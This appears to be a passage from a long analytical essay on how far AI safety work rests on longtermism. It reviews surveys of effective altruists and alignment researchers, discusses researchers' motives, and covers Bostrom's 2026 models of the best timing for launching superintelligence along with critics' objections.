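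In estimates published in April 2023, Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He gave a 22% chance that AI would take over, but only an 11% chance that most people would die as a result. If that ratio still holds, someone who counts only deaths should take his 2026 warning about half as seriously as someone who cares about who controls the future. A takeover that left most people alive might still be very bad for them.

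On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. These grounds concern what companies may do to the public today, so the court would not have to decide what future generations are owed.

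Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, had already campaigned against deepfakes in elections. By the critics' account, talk of extinction distracts groups like this from real harms, but Public Citizen now treats extinction as a consumer protection issue too.

### New labels

Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" in 2023. The new name describes the events that the grants should prevent rather than a reason for caring about AI and pandemics, so it also suits grant recipients who think only about people now alive.

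The funder chose the new name after FTX had made the word "longtermism" embarrassing, so it may have changed only its marketing, not its ethical views. Torres had already complained in 2021 that some effective altruists wanted to talk more about climate change for the sake of the movement's image. Since either change could explain the new name, the name is better evidence about which reasons persuade outsiders than about which ones motivate the staff.

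In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It said that it wanted to advise many donors rather than mainly Moskovitz and Tuna, and that a coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it. It renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI". None of this was a statement that the foundation had abandoned longtermism.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, citing national security and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This resembles the narrowing that Silva and Oduro describe, but ministers arrived at it out of concern about weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud against people living in Britain.

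## 2022 to 2026: what surveys and interviews show about researchers' motives

The most direct way to learn whether AI safety researchers depend on longtermism would be to ask them two questions. Would you still do this work if only people alive now counted? Would you still do it if AI threatened only people who will live centuries from now? Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second is motivated by concern for people alive today. No to the first and yes to the second would suggest a longtermist. Yes to both is harder to interpret, because the person may have two sufficient moral reasons or may just enjoy the work.

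Most of the evidence on researchers' motives is indirect. The organisers of the most relevant surveys and interview studies asked effective altruists about priorities, AI experts about danger, and trainees about careers, but they did not ask researchers whether longtermism motivates their work. Some researchers have explained their motives in public. Neel Nanda, for example, wrote that he did not really call himself a longtermist, but his account can't show how common his reasons are.

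### Effective altruists who put AI first

The largest body of data comes from Rethink Priorities' recurring survey of effective altruists. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, describe the 2022 round, which about 3,000 people answered. It was the first round to include the statement that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. The results showed that 46% agreed and 37% disagreed, with answers clustered on either side rather than in the middle. Because the statement expresses strong longtermism, some of those who disagreed may hold a weaker form of longtermism.

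Nearly 64% gave their highest rating to at least one cause that Elsey and Moss class as longtermist, a group that includes AI, pandemics and nuclear war. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of the sample, or over a quarter of those who gave one of these causes their highest rating, did so without agreeing that the far future matters most. A good deal of the support for these causes therefore comes from people who reject strong longtermism or have no opinion on it.

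Rethink Priorities repeated the survey in 2024 and received about 1,850 responses. AI risk was called a top priority by 35% of respondents, and global health and poverty by 30%. Opinion on longtermism was still split into two camps, with the average close to neutral. Since 2022, the average rating for AI risk had risen, while agreement with the longtermist statement had slipped by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so a spread of longtermist ideas can't explain the rise. Forecasts that dangerous AI would arrive sooner might explain it, because they would have given longtermists and everyone else a reason to rate AI risk higher.

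Respondents to the 2024 questionnaire also said how they would divide the movement's resources between broad categories. Those who rated AI higher gave almost twice as much to the "longtermist" category. A reader had asked why AI counted as longtermist when so many people expected trouble within ten years. David Moss, who worked on both surveys, replied that the question was reasonable but that AI's supporters were not allocating their resources to the near-term categories.

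The category's full label was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and the main alternatives were near-term causes focused on humans or on animals. Someone who feared a catastrophe only for her own family's sake would therefore have chosen it too, as with the broad categories in the 2019 survey. A supplementary survey of about 600 people, run from December 2023 to January 2024, avoided this problem by listing AI by name. On average, respondents gave AI 23% of resources and other existential risks 16%. The total of 39% is fairly close to the 35% that the longtermist category received later in 2024, as one would expect if people treated that category mainly as the one for catastrophic risks.

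Agreement with the explicit statement about the far future is better evidence, and people who agreed with it tended to rate AI higher in both rounds. But in 2022 they also tended to be comfortable with long shots, to be willing to risk having no impact, and to expect most of the future's value to come from digital minds. All four attitudes were linked to higher ratings for AI, and much less to higher ratings for biosecurity and nuclear security. Longtermism alone would not easily explain this difference, since longtermists also have plenty of reason to fear an engineered pandemic. Some of the link with AI may come from a readiness to act on speculative arguments. In 2024, people who rated AI highly were also less inclined to defer to mainstream experts.

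### From a correlation to a motive

Suppose that 100 longtermists and 100 other effective altruists answer a survey, and that 60 of the longtermists and 30 of the others put AI first. The correlation is strong, and the 30 don't need longtermism to put AI first, but the survey doesn't show how many of the 60 do. If none of the 60 would put AI first without longtermism, it accounts for 60 of the 90 people who do so. If the 100 longtermists would otherwise answer like the other group, about 30 of them would put AI first anyway, and longtermism accounts for only 30 of the 90.

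Concern about AI can also lead people to longtermism. A student who is worried about AI may join a local effective altruism group and first hear about longtermism there. In the 2022 data, 47% of highly engaged members gave their top rating only to longtermist causes, and 13% only to near-term ones. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26% and 31%. Members may adopt longtermism as they get more involved, or people who dislike it may gradually leave. A single survey isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

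Elsey and Moss also asked people in the supplementary survey what had drawn them to effective altruism. Most said that the movement's ideas had mattered more than its particular causes. Those ideas include caring about distant strangers and comparing charities by results, which a person can accept without thinking about the far future, so the answers don't show that longtermism motivated them.

The supplement asked one question of the right kind, which was whether respondents would still have got involved if the movement had done little on the causes they cared about most at the time. Of the respondents, 57% thought they at least probably would have, and 32% thought it more likely that they would not have. These answers are guesses about a hypothetical situation, but people were able to answer and their answers varied, so a survey of safety researchers could practically ask a similar question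 about present and future lives.

Most people in these surveys are not safety researchers, and many safety researchers have no connection to effective altruism.

### A survey of both groups

In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, separately surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

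About 25% of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed. They had predicted that more than 40% would agree. This result is weak evidence about people in AI safety, because AE Studio deliberately excluded technical alignment researchers from this sample. The sample also leaned towards animal welfare. Respondents could choose which charity received their $40, and of the roughly 165 choices on the company's list, about half went to animal charities and 17 to the Long-Term Future Fund.

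Moss disputed the result in the comments. In his own larger samples, the most engaged effective altruists put AI and biosecurity first. He also pointed out that a person could favour longtermist causes without wanting the movement to have a primary focus.

AE Studio reports answers on longtermism only for the effective altruists, not for the alignment researchers. The published results for the researchers concern their field. They generally did not think that current work was on track to solve alignment in time, more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and most did not expect AGI within five years. One optional question, which asked them to describe the typical alignment researcher, gives indirect evidence about motives. AE Studio used a language model to summarize the replies, and the summary mentions pragmatic altruism, ambition and intrinsic motivation. It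 doesn't specify whether the altruism is towards people alive now or people who might live later.

Both groups also filled in a questionnaire on moral attitudes. Both scored high on compassion, which here means empathy, fairness and care for the vulnerable, but the effective altruists scored significantly higher. The researchers scored higher on liberty, meaning personal freedom and resistance to government control. Their lower compassion score could fit longtermists, who might care about humanity in the abstract and so perhaps about its distant future, but it could also fit engineers who took up safety because the problems are interesting. Gender may explain some of the gap, since 84% of the researchers were male, compared with 60% of the effective altruists, and women tend to score higher on questions about care.

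The mistaken predictions may matter more for the study of motives than the scores do. If people in these circles overestimate how longtermist everybody else is, a young researcher applying for a grant has a reason to describe her work in longtermist terms, whatever she privately cares about. Since the collapse of FTX, a researcher talking to a journalist or a minister has had the opposite incentive. The reasons people give probably depend a good deal on who is asking.

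### Patience with money

AE Studio also tested how heavily respondents discount money that arrives later, using a questionnaire on which people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum after a delay. More than 70% of the combined sample were extremely patient, which the company thought made sense for "rationalist longtermist thinkers".

The delays in such questionnaires are weeks or months. For example, a respondent might choose between $50 today and $60 in two months. Waiting earns 20% in two months, far more than any savings account pays, so anyone who can cover this month's rent should wait. The person who waits also gets the money herself, so her choice shows how she treats her own interests over a short period, not how much she cares about strangers.

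Someone can be patient over months and still care very little about the far future. Suppose she discounts other people's well-being by 1% a year just because it comes later. A benefit two months away then counts for 99.8% of what it would count for today, so she would score as very patient on the questionnaire. But a life a thousand years from now counts for about one 21,000th of a life today, so Greaves and MacAskill's argument would not persuade her.

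### AI experts and the danger

Surveys of AI experts include people outside these two communities, but they mostly measure how dangerous respondents think AI is. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 answers. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most knew little of the safety literature. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's claim that very different AIs would seek the same intermediate goals. The paper's detailed figures instead imply that 37% knew at least a little about it, but on either count most respondents did not.

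This is mild evidence that concern about catastrophe doesn't require longtermism. Few of these people had read the safety literature, so few can have absorbed the longtermist case along with it. But they could agree that researchers "should be concerned" without committing to anything, and 43% of the same sample thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated. None of the nine statements Field asked them to rate was about future generations or why a person might care.

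Only about ten of the respondents worked in AI safety, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. They agreed more strongly than the sample as a whole (an average of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.3) that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about. Ten people are too few to support a general conclusion. But if concern for AIs does motivate some researchers, neither of the two standard arguments quite covers that motive, because AIs with a welfare might exist within a few years, rather than in the far future, and they are not among the people alive today.

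### What interviewees volunteered

Interviews could in principle reveal more about researchers' motives than tick-box surveys. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The standard questions were about what human-level AI would look like, whether it could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, which research would help most, and what mistakes the field had made. None was about why the interviewees did the work. Most of them understood "existential catastrophe" in Ord's sense, but their choice of definition doesn't show what motivated them.

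Some interviewees offered opinions about other people's motives. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, offered the most pointed one. She said that "longtermism was developed basically so that AI safety could be the most important cause" according to the calculations that effective altruists use. On her account, the interest in AI came first and the ethics came afterwards to justify it.

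This is only partly right as history. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" did not discuss AI as a danger, which would be a strange omission if its argument had been built to promote AI safety. Her description fits Yudkowsky better, since he worked towards superintelligence for years before he argued that it was dangerous. It may also fit some people who joined later. If so, a survey would record them as longtermists who work on AI, even though longtermism didn't bring them to the field.

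Two interviewees complained that many people in AI safety had dismissed AI ethics because extinction was "infinitely more important". This is a small piece of evidence for longtermist thinking in the field, since someone who counts only people alive today could consider 8 billion deaths far worse than a discriminatory algorithm, but not infinitely worse. However, the evidence is second-hand, and the people quoted may have been exaggerating.

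McLean chose interviewees partly for their varied opinions and seniority, and partly because they were easy to find. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. Yudkowsky's ideas have had the most influence there, so it would have been useful to compare its staff's reasons with those of people at AI companies.

### What persuaded people

Apart, a research organisation that runs alignment hackathons, asked people how they had come to accept the arguments for AI safety. The announcement, *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, describes a plan to compare how people first encountered the subject, and what they thought of it then, with the arguments they find convincing now. Apart recruited on the EA Forum and in a Facebook group about AI safety, among other places, and expected about 100 responses. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building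 insights*, a member of the team later described a survey of 70 people that was basically about "what converted you" and offered to share the data privately.

Even complete results would answer only half of the question. An argument can convince someone that AI is dangerous, but whether she then leaves her job to work on the problem depends on what she cares about. Two people can find the same chapter of *Superintelligence* convincing, one thinking of her grandchildren and the other of humanity's far future. To learn about respondents' motives, Apart would have had to ask what they thought would be lost in an AI catastrophe.

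In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers, most of whom did not work on safety. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, an analysis of the interviews, concludes that researchers are more likely to take up an alignment project if someone shows them a concrete problem close to their current work than if someone presents general philosophical ideas. If most machine learning researchers who move into alignment do so this way, many of them may never have needed a view on future generations.

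### Inferring motives from a culture

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues instead study the field as a community, examining four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk are "foundational" to AI safety, and that these activities keep the community together and spread its moral convictions to companies and governments.

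Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who wants to understand the ethical consequences of the technology she is learning to build. She looks for like-minded people, joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, and ends up building language models at a company. The story is believable, and they think it approximates a real career path. Her motives include wanting to do good, finding company and building a career. The books and forum posts around her discuss longtermism, but her story would be much the same if she skipped those parts.

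The method is good at showing what a newcomer will hear and which ideas get funding, but it can't show which of those ideas a particular person acts on. Similarly, a Catholic hospital has religious foundations, but some of its nurses work there because it is close to home.

Drawing on earlier work, Silva and Oduro describe safety researchers as "bound by shared commitments to long-term and catastrophic risk" and say the group bases its beliefs on total utilitarianism. A study of motives has to separate concern about long-term risk from concern about catastrophic risk, which their phrase combines. And if even effective altruists split into two camps over strong longtermism, it is unlikely that everyone in AI safety, which also includes academics and company engineers, is committed to it.

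### Trainees and leaders

A better test would be to ask people about their motives as they enter the field. The obvious place to do this is MATS, a fellowship that pairs about 120 trainees at a time with mentors in AI safety. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. It asked where they worked, what funding and publications they had, and how they thought the programme had helped, but not about their motives. According to an analysis of the replies, successful alumni were the most likely to answer. A search found no study of motives among staff at AI companies, where a growing share of safety research takes place.

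Some recent evidence about leaders comes from February 2026, when people invited to a summit on existential risk said in advance where the field should put more resources. Of these, 59 let the organisers publish their answers. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25% and thought AGI was as likely as not by 2033. Most respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. They also favoured more work on "better futures", or improving how well things go if humanity survives. On average, they leaned very slightly towards putting fewer resources into the danger that misaligned AI takes over.

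These preferences look more longtermist than anything in the surveys of experts. The first fits either motive, because a dictatorship backed by AI would be terrible for people now alive. But someone who mainly feared being killed by AI in the 2030s would be less likely to ask for research on how good a surviving civilisation turns out to be. A few of the comments also seem longtermist. One respondent would not count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately handed control to a successor species that kept many human values.

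But the respondents were asked about the next dollar, and may have thought that misalignment was already getting enough attention. Those who expected AGI by 2032 did want more spent on it. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the summit, and one critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. So the answers suggest that people who set priorities in this part of AI safety still have longtermist concerns, but they don't show what motivates the researchers whose work those people fund.

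### Interest, pay, friends and fear

All this assumes that the motive is moral. People choose jobs for many other reasons, and AI safety offers most of the usual ones.

Interest in the work is probably the most common motive. Elmore told McLean that people in the field persuade themselves that the best way to save the world is work they "also happen to find fun and interesting". She thought this was why so many had hoped for a technical solution and neglected politics. Her complaint is plausible in a field full of mathematicians and programmers. But interest is a better explanation of which kind of safety work people pick than of why they chose safety, since a programmer who only wanted interesting problems could have found them, with better pay, in making AI more capable.

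Money is a weaker explanation for beginners than for established researchers. MATS offered fellows in summer 2026 a stipend of $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals. That is $1,250 a week, which is generous for a student but low for an experienced engineer. However, the mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where salaries are far higher, so an ambitious student might see the fellowship as a route to a job there. About 80% of the programme's alumni now work in AI safety or security. They evidently wanted to stay in the field, but this doesn't distinguish idealists from careerists, since both would want to stay.

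Practical matters also affect who can act on their motives. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports on a 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people enter the field. Respondents from industry were much more interested than academics in jobs, internships and fellowships, and in the signalling value of what was on offer. Of 61 people who answered a survey about an introductory course on AGI safety, the vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. These answers don't make the respondents insincere, since altruists also need an income.

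Friends and admired figures also influence researchers' motives. Four of McLean's interviewees thought that too many people in the field do not think for themselves. Alex Turner was concerned about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers, and Daniel Filan described newcomers asking for the approved way to get involved. A researcher who has adopted her reasons from people she admires will report them honestly in a survey, but they may not be what keeps her in the job. Both her longtermism and her work on AI might come from following her friends.

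The present-lives argument would lead us to expect that researchers are motivated by fear for themselves or their families, but hardly anyone has measured this. AE Studio found that alignment researchers and effective altruists both score higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as anxiety, and suggested that this may partly explain why they are drawn to the work. But an anxious person might dread her own death, her children's deaths or the loss of the whole future, and neuroticism scores don't distinguish between these fears. Lifland pointed out that one researcher barely changes the risk, but people often act on fear without calculating how much difference they can make, and a parent may feel better working on the danger than waiting for it.

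Most researchers surely have several of these motives at once. A researcher might enjoy the mathematics, have most of her friends in the field, worry about her daughter and believe that trillions of people might live after her. If her employer halved her salary she might leave, but it would be misleading to say she does safety work for the money, since she could earn as much elsewhere. If she stopped believing in those future people, she might change nothing for years, or malaria might slowly come to seem more urgent to her, and she may not know which would happen.

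A study that followed the same researchers over time could test MacAskill's prediction that people who came to AI safety out of fear would lose interest if the danger receded, since researchers revise their forecasts often enough. It could record their forecasts and what they say they care about, then track who changes jobs after deciding that AI is less dangerous than they thought. An altruist who counts only present lives should eventually move to something like providing bednets, and a longtermist should be slower to leave. Someone drawn to the field by the mathematics would probably stay, so the study would also need to ask people whether they liked their work.

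## 2026: where the two lines of reasoning disagree about the pace of AI

A longtermist and someone who counts only present lives can support the same AI safety research and still disagree about how long to wait before launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Bostrom noted at the end of "Astronomical Waste" that delay can be far worse for people now alive than for humanity's long-run future. MacAskill warned in 2022 that people recruited through the present-lives argument might one day want to speed AI up. In February 2026 Bostrom worked out what timing would suit existing people, and his answer was much sooner than most advocates of AI safety would like.

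### Surgery for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who already exist and leaves an analysis that includes future generations to later work. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, not to Russian roulette as other writers have, because the patient may die in the operation but will die of the disease without it.

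His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left.
2. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.
3. Launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, so life expectancy after the decision to launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.

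That is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below 97%. The limit depends on how much longer people would live and how much better their lives would be.

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Even if superintelligence added only 20 years, launching it would raise life expectancy as long as the risk was below a third. Bostrom said in the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. He wanted to rebut people who claim or imply that risks of this size would shorten the average life. He also said it would be highly misleading to read the model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable.

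### Waiting for safety research

In practice people could wait for the risk to fall. Bostrom therefore adds safety progress, which removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. He also assumes that one in 40 people dies each year until launch. The next table gives the best time to launch if the risk starts at 50%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
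|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years matter less and less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

In the first row, existing people should wait longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If it achieves almost nothing, they gain little by waiting, and if it works very quickly, they don't need to wait long.

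Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of distant centuries, while an early death remains almost as bad. A better life after launch shortens the wait again. The last row covers people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. A person who values every year equally should be indifferent to that bet, but Bostrom thinks few people would take it. Allowing for this makes the model's recommendations only slightly more cautious. If the risk falls 10% a year, people in the last row would launch when it is still about 21%, or 48% if it falls only 1% a year.

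Lower starting risks leave little reason to wait. In the simplest version, with progress of 10% a year, a starting risk of 20% justifies an eight-month delay, while a starting risk of 5% justifies none.

### The same choice with future generations counted

A simplified version of Bostrom's model can show what a longtermist should do, which his tables don't. In this illustrative example, the risk starts at 50% and falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year, and the life that people enjoy before launch doesn't count.

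Suppose the risk is currently *p*. Waiting a little longer reduces it at a yearly rate of *s* × *p*, where *s* is the rate of safety progress. Waiting also has a cost, because a share *m* of whatever the decision-maker hopes to save disappears each year. That loss matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the yearly cost is *m* × (1 − *p*). It pays to wait until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

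*p* = *m* / (*m* + *s*)

For existing people, *m* is the ordinary death rate of one in 40 (0.025). The best moment comes when the risk has fallen to 0.025 / 0.125, or 20%, which takes about 9 years.

On the total view, the most important thing is for humanity to survive long enough to launch AI safely, so *m* is the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI. If *m* is one in 1,000, the figure Stern used, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes about 39 years.

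| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

Both sides would spend nine years on safety research before launching, but they disagree about waiting another thirty. During those thirty years, roughly 3.4 billion of the people now alive would die, and the chance of losing humanity's future at launch would fall from 20% to 1%. If the starting risk were 10%, an immediate launch would be best for existing people, while someone with the total view would wait 23 years.

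How long a longtermist would wait for superintelligence depends on how safe the world is without it. If other dangers posed a 1% risk of extinction each year, the wait in the example would fall from 39 years to 17.

The gap would also narrow if people now alive were less likely to die while waiting. In the example, if ordinary medicine cut their death rate by 90%, they should wait about 30 years. Bostrom likewise writes that if people became confident that a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline was coming within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years.

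One commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. The criticism is fair, since the result depends heavily on that likelihood. Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for existing people, but has been slow so far. He added that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting perspective would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

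### Hurrying towards AGI and then pausing

The tables above assume that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. In a later model, Bostrom drops both assumptions and expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it in their work.

In one version of this model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after AGI arrives and by 25% over the following year. It then falls 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk is 20% or 50% when AGI arrives, existing people should pause for 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. If it is 5%, they should pause for less than four months.

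The answer changes more when people can also choose how soon AGI arrives. Suppose AGI is ten years away, and safety research would reduce the risk by 5% a year. With a risk of 20% or 50% today, existing people would do best if developers could build AGI now and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A longtermist would want to keep those ten years because, on the total view, a 5% cut in a large risk is well worth a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction from something else. A longtermist would also want a much longer pause. If AGI arrived with a 20% risk and safety then improved on Bostrom's schedule, the rule from the example would give a pause of about 33 years instead of 1.3. Most of that time would be spent on the slow progress at the end, which isn't worth the wait for the existing people Bostrom considers.

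Bostrom also considers a case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is and researchers test it repeatedly. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. In one version, testing moves the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years after AGI arrives and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by about two years and slightly raises the risk. The tests he models are infrequent and not very sensitive, so better ones would help more.

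He doesn't treat any of this as a complete policy. A pause might come too early, so that people lose patience before it would be useful. It might also push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

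Most of these dangers should worry longtermists too. A pause that moves the work to a more reckless developer is bad for everyone, and never developing advanced technology would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. A commenter replied that many items on the list describe pauses that fail, so they aren't arguments against a pause that works. That is true, but someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail.

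### Eight billion patients

The surgery comparison is weakest on the question of who decides. A heart patient chooses for himself and risks only his own life. Building superintelligence would risk the lives of 8 billion people at once, and they have different reasons to want it.

By the same rule, somebody in the illustration above with eight years left to live should want an immediate launch at a 50% risk, while somebody with 60 years left should want to wait more than 12 years. Bostrom acknowledges these conflicts and says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. He argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for everyone is earlier.

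Bostrom considers the opposing idea that a life is like a cup, full at about 70 years, so dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. That would favour the young and a considerably later launch. He rejects the idea because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. Offered a shorter life in excellent health instead of another year in their current state, more than two-thirds would sacrifice no more than a month.

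In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the most momentous step in human history, though he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He doubts that a majority would agree. If an average person were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects that they would not say 20% or even 1%, and would think the question was crazy.

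Häggström's 2024 case for AI safety work did not mention future generations, and his demand for consent doesn't depend on them either. A person who cares only about people now alive can insist that nobody risk those people's lives without asking them. This is a strong objection to a company that launches superintelligence because of a calculation that people would benefit, but a weaker objection to the calculation itself. On LessWrong, Bostrom said that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery but may still want somebody to analyse the risks. He added that processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate would probably settle the matter anyway.

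Another commenter wondered why the models assume that everyone gets the longer life. If only the world's 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. In a less extreme case, where a tenth of the population got the treatment, the average would be 176 years and the acceptable risk would still be 77%. Unequal access therefore has little effect on the acceptable risk unless it is very unequal, though the other nine-tenths would be taking the risk for somebody else's benefit. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but he sets such questions aside in his paper.

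Many people also don't want to live for centuries. If extra years are worth nothing to them, only a better life can justify the gamble. Under Bostrom's formula, a risk of up to 50% is justified if their lives would become twice as good without becoming longer, and no risk is justified if their lives would not improve.

### What existing people want for the future

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a different objection in the LessWrong discussion. He pointed out that Bostrom counts only the length and quality of people's own lives, but people also want their children to be happy, the world not to end and the society around them to make sense to them. These are wishes of existing people, so someone with a person-affecting view could count them.

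Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but that people also love their parents, who need an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world, since most technology is already a black box to them. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had left for possible future work.

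Even allowing for that last reply, Bostrom's models would record no loss if everyone became infertile tomorrow but otherwise lived happily until they died. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was sure that practically any politician would call this a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments behave more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they weigh all possible future people equally. He pointed out that they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people now alive, and leave their debts to later generations. Both can be right, because people can care about humanity's survival, but much less than a total utilitarian would.

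Habryka also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Under Bostrom's first model, any of them should have accepted a 95% chance of extinction for a 5% chance of living 1,400 years. If even one had taken that bet, we would probably not exist.

Another reader built a similar test from a footnote in which Bostrom explains that the risk in the models can stand for the share of the population that dies at launch. A 97% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years of life. The reader thought that nearly everybody would find the second option monstrous, but that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it, because the 240 million survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if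 the expected results are the same, and that some people also object to such unequal outcomes.

Häggström suspects that Bostrom's disclaimers serve as a "deniability clause" that lets him say he was only working out what one moral view implies, while readers remember the case for speed. Häggström worries in particular that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Habryka complains that Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view.

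Bostrom wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more complex view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" where several moral theories each get some votes. In earlier papers he had worked out what follows if future people count fully, and he considered it healthy to do the same for another view that philosophers take seriously. This is reasonable, and he states the paper's limits in its subtitle. But a policymaker can't act on one moral theory's answer without knowing what the others recommend.

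A commenter's calculation gives some idea of how a vote might go if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress that cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's simplest timing model is eight months, after which people can expect to live 1,120 years. If they accepted a tenth less, or 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's table for that model grew by at least four years, and launching immediately was no longer best in any case. A modest concern for the future is therefore enough to justify waiting years longer, if people really would give up a century of life that they don't yet have.

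### How much depends on living longer

Bostrom's willingness to take risks comes mainly from the extra years of life, and economic modelling supports this. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for AI that makes it richer. The choice in that paper is whether to use the technology at all, whereas in his 2025 work he asks how much to spend on reducing the risk.

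These figures come from an earlier draft, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the simplest model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. If people's well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling helps equally, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

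If well-being instead levels off at a ceiling as wealth grows, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start in either case.

In a second model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. Jones starts with people who live 100 years on average and whose consumption grows 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting when well-being levels off.

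| What AI delivers | Lives no longer | Life expectancy doubles to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 29.0% |
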